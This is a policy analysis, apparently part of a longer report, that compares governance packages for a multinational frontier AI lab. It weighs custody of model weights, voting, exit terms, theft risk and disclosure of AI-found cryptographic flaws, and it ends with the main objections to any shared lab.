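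Telling more people makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows the secret has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month. If 15 researchers and the five panel members know for two months, the chance of a leak is about 4%. Adding two officials from each of the nine governments raises it to 7%. If each government told 20 people instead of two, it would be 33%. The limit of two officials is worth defending, even though ministers will want to brief their staff.

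The notice could also help a rival with strong models find the weakness faster by revealing which algorithm to examine. The NSA avoided this by leaving out the algorithms, but a vague warning may not persuade people to act quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Martin reports that Britain has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for its highest-priority systems.

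Sixty days would also be wrong for an ordinary software flaw, which somebody can patch. In October 2026, government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after an AI-discovered flaw in the programming language PHP was disclosed, according to EUalive's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble*. For such flaws, the lab should publish the warning together with the patch and tell member governments only a few days earlier.

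The ban on attacks would be the hardest part to enforce. Several members have intelligence agencies that break codes, and a secret weakness is valuable to them. The panel could keep the method from these agencies, but a member with its own copy of the model could secretly look for the same weakness.

Some cryptographers would object to this much secrecy. Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI codebreaking has arrived at an ideal time, because the world is choosing new standards and public attacks can show which ones deserve confidence. The rule should therefore let researchers publish attacks on proposed standards that nobody uses yet. It also needs a matching provision in American law, because otherwise the US government could classify a result and prevent the panel from telling the other members.

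### Three complete packages

The three packages below assume a US-led lab with nine founders. "Consultation" is the closest to Belfield's design, and "shared control" corrects and extends Forethought's. "Equal copies" is a literal form of co-ownership.

| Choice | Consultation | Shared control | Equal copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | No public money for rival frontier training | A full training limit, introduced in stages, with a reserve that could restart in about a year | A full training limit from the start |
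| Votes | The lead state decides after hearing its partners | Weighted votes, with joint consent for reserved decisions | One vote each; five of nine decide |
| Custody | One copy, in the lead state | Six of nine key shares unlock the model; three sites run it | Each member has a copy it can run and alter |
| Access | Queries and adaptation through an interface | The lead state's version, with a supply guarantee | Whatever each member's chips can run |
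| Compute | All in the lead state | Half outside the lead state | An equal share in each member state |
| Exit | A year's notice and no refund | Terms depend on who broke the agreement | The leaver keeps its copy and the code |

The same five events would affect them very differently:

| Event | Consultation | Shared control | Equal copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead state cuts access | Bad: partners lose the models at once | Fair: essential services continue | Good: the current model keeps running |
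| A partner loses a vote on military use | Bad: it can only protest or leave | Fair: rules agreed in advance limit the damage | Bad: any member can ignore the result |
| A host seizes a site | Bad: the host gets everything | Fair: the host may get one model | Fair: partners lose chips but no models |
| A spy tries to steal the weights | Good: one site to attack | Fair: three sites | Bad: nine sites |
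| A member leaves | Good: it takes little with it | Fair: it takes some methods | Bad: it takes the current model |

**The lead state cuts access.** Under consultation, partners would be in the same position as Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. They could still use their private developers' models, because they had only promised to withhold public money. Under shared control, a site outside the United States would take over essential services within a day, but office workers might wait weeks for normal capacity. The allies could still unlock a newer model if six of them agreed and had an encrypted copy. Equal copies would work best at first, since no partner would need permission to keep running the model. But partners would get no updates and might have trouble replacing their American chips.

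**A partner loses a vote on military use.** Suppose most members want a rule that lets the model help select targets for armed drones, and New Zealand objects. Under consultation, the United States would decide, and New Zealand could state its objection or leave. Under shared control, New Zealand would need three other founders to block the rule. If it failed, the ban on using the model against members would still apply, and New Zealand could keep its own forces out of such operations. Under equal copies, the vote would have almost no effect, because even if New Zealand won, the other members could remove the relevant refusals from their own copies.

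**A host seizes a site.** Under consultation, every data centre is in the lead state, so that state could take over the whole lab. Shared control limits the loss. If Canada seized its site, it might copy the model running there, but the others could lock it out of the next one and continue elsewhere. If the United States did the same, it would have half the compute and probably the latest model. Its partners would keep their services, but the United States might build the next model first. Under equal copies, a host that seized a site would gain extra chips but no model it didn't already have, and the other members would have to train on the remaining chips.

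**A spy tries to steal the weights.** If each site has an illustrative 2% risk of theft a year, the total annual risk is 2% for consultation, about 6% for shared control and about 17% for equal copies. The harm from a theft would be much the same in all three. With nine copies, though, each government could blame the others for the leak. The lab could make tiny changes to each copy's weights so that a stolen copy could be traced, although a thief might obscure these changes with further training. Under consultation, the lead state could hide a theft from its partners.

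**A member leaves.** Under consultation, a departing member would keep some experience of adapting the models and could fund its own developers with public money again. Under shared control, it would also take researchers who knew the lab's methods, but the one-year ban on frontier work and a new encryption key would slow it down. Under equal copies, it would leave with the current model, the code and enough chips to start a rival lab the next day, and the other members could not make it delete anything.

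Shared control is the only package that has no bad result and could justify closing a serious national programme. But it depends on the most untested parts: chips that resist tampering, a reliable outside site and American laws that Congress has not passed. If those parts failed, shared control would be much more like consultation. A partner that can get only consultation may still find it worthwhile, provided it promises equally little in return. Equal copies would suit a government whose only fear was a cut-off, but its partners would bear much of the risk.

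### Which rights can replace one another

Some protections can take the place of more dangerous ones:

| Right | Possible substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Guaranteed capacity at home, on machines the lab's staff run | Freedom to alter the model |
| Altering the main model | Extra weights trained on the partner's data | Control over refusals |
| A vote on every deployment | Automatic release after agreed tests | The power to hold back a dangerous model |
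| A large refund on exit | Chips, a reserve team and a sealed model | The money |

Guaranteed capacity at home is the most useful of these. It can keep hospitals running during a cut-off, and the lab's filters and mixed staff make misuse harder. By Leicht's figures, the 124,000 chips Japan needed for essential services in the earlier example would cost about $12 billion, and New Zealand's 5,000 would cost about $500 million.

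Any machine that runs the model has to hold the weights, so computing capacity at home does not reduce the risk of theft. If all nine members insisted on it, thieves would again have nine targets. Most partners should instead accept reserved capacity in a neighbouring member state. For instance, New Zealand could use a site in Australia if the agreement stopped Australia from taking that capacity in a crisis.

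Other rights have no good substitute. If the only machines that can run the model are in one state, that state can ignore a vote and deny the other members access. A member with its own machines still needs a vote to stop the others from approving a dangerous use. A key share is of little use to a member with nowhere to run the model. Members also need early warning of weaknesses in their communications, because compensation cannot recover secrets that an enemy has already read. Nothing else in the package makes up for a lead state keeping a better model in a national lab.

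### The case against any shared lab

A shared lab could be less secure than a national one even if no member misused its AI. Forethought concedes that involving more actors could make information security harder. The counterargument is that governments could protect a lab better than companies do, and Belfield expects a joint project to bring frontier training into facilities with extensive security controls.

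That reply works only if the shared lab replaces the existing ones. Suppose three private labs each have a 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a year, so the chance of at least one theft is 14%. Replacing them with a shared lab that has three sites, each with a 2% chance of theft, would cut the total to 6%. If the private labs kept running alongside the shared one, it would rise to 19%. The lead state's promise to close rival projects therefore matters for security as well as fairness.

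Slow decisions are a second drawback. Forethought worries that bureaucracy could make the project fall behind its competitors or handle a dangerous system incompetently. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in methods. At that rate, a lab whose methods were two months behind would need about 20% more compute to match a rival. Forethought proposes that the project fund training runs 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. A threefold advantage would offset a year's delay, and the lab could use some of its lead to pause when a model looked dangerous. But the members would have to agree to pay for those runs, and that decision would also be slow.

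Critics also fear concentrated power. A single lab with a monopoly on the most capable AI would tempt anyone who wanted to dominate the others to seize it, and less competition could mean less innovation. Forethought says it hesitates over this when comparing the project with well-regulated private companies. But private development also has hidden concentrations of power. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, partly through NSA reviews that are more thorough than the public knows.

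Forethought's main reply is that several overseers make abuse harder. Each country will demand protections against the others, and the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want authoritarian power than a single democratic leader picked at random. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this is right. Suppose each of nine leaders has an independent 5% chance of wanting to abuse the model:

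| Who can use the model for abuse | Chance that someone can and wants to |
|---|---|
| One lead state acting alone | 5% |
| Any six founders acting together | About 1 in 870,000 |
| Any of nine founders acting alone | 37% |

The real chance of six leaders going along with an abuse would be much higher, because a war or a panic could affect them all at once. Even so, joint control greatly reduces the danger, while separate copies create more danger than leaving the model with one country. The reply therefore supports shared control but counts against equal copies. The reply fails for any decision the United States can make alone with its 52% of the votes.

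Rivals may react badly to any version. China could see an alliance of nine countries building AGI as an attempt to dominate China, and respond by racing, stealing the weights or attacking data centres. Forethought lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats other countries might make against an American project, but does not explain why China would react more calmly to a larger one.

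Forethought's answer is to give outsiders a stake. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access, equity, and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could join, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Belfield's plan also includes agreements with adversaries, but as the last step, once the allied project is working.

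The offer to China looks too small. Under Forethought's formula, if every other country outside the founding group also qualified, China would receive just under 1% of the equity, too little for a board seat unless it bought more. In exchange, it would have to give up frontier training and trust a promise from a lab in which the United States held the majority. To reduce China's alarm, partners would need to offer something it could check for itself, such as inspections showing that the lab was not preparing an attack.
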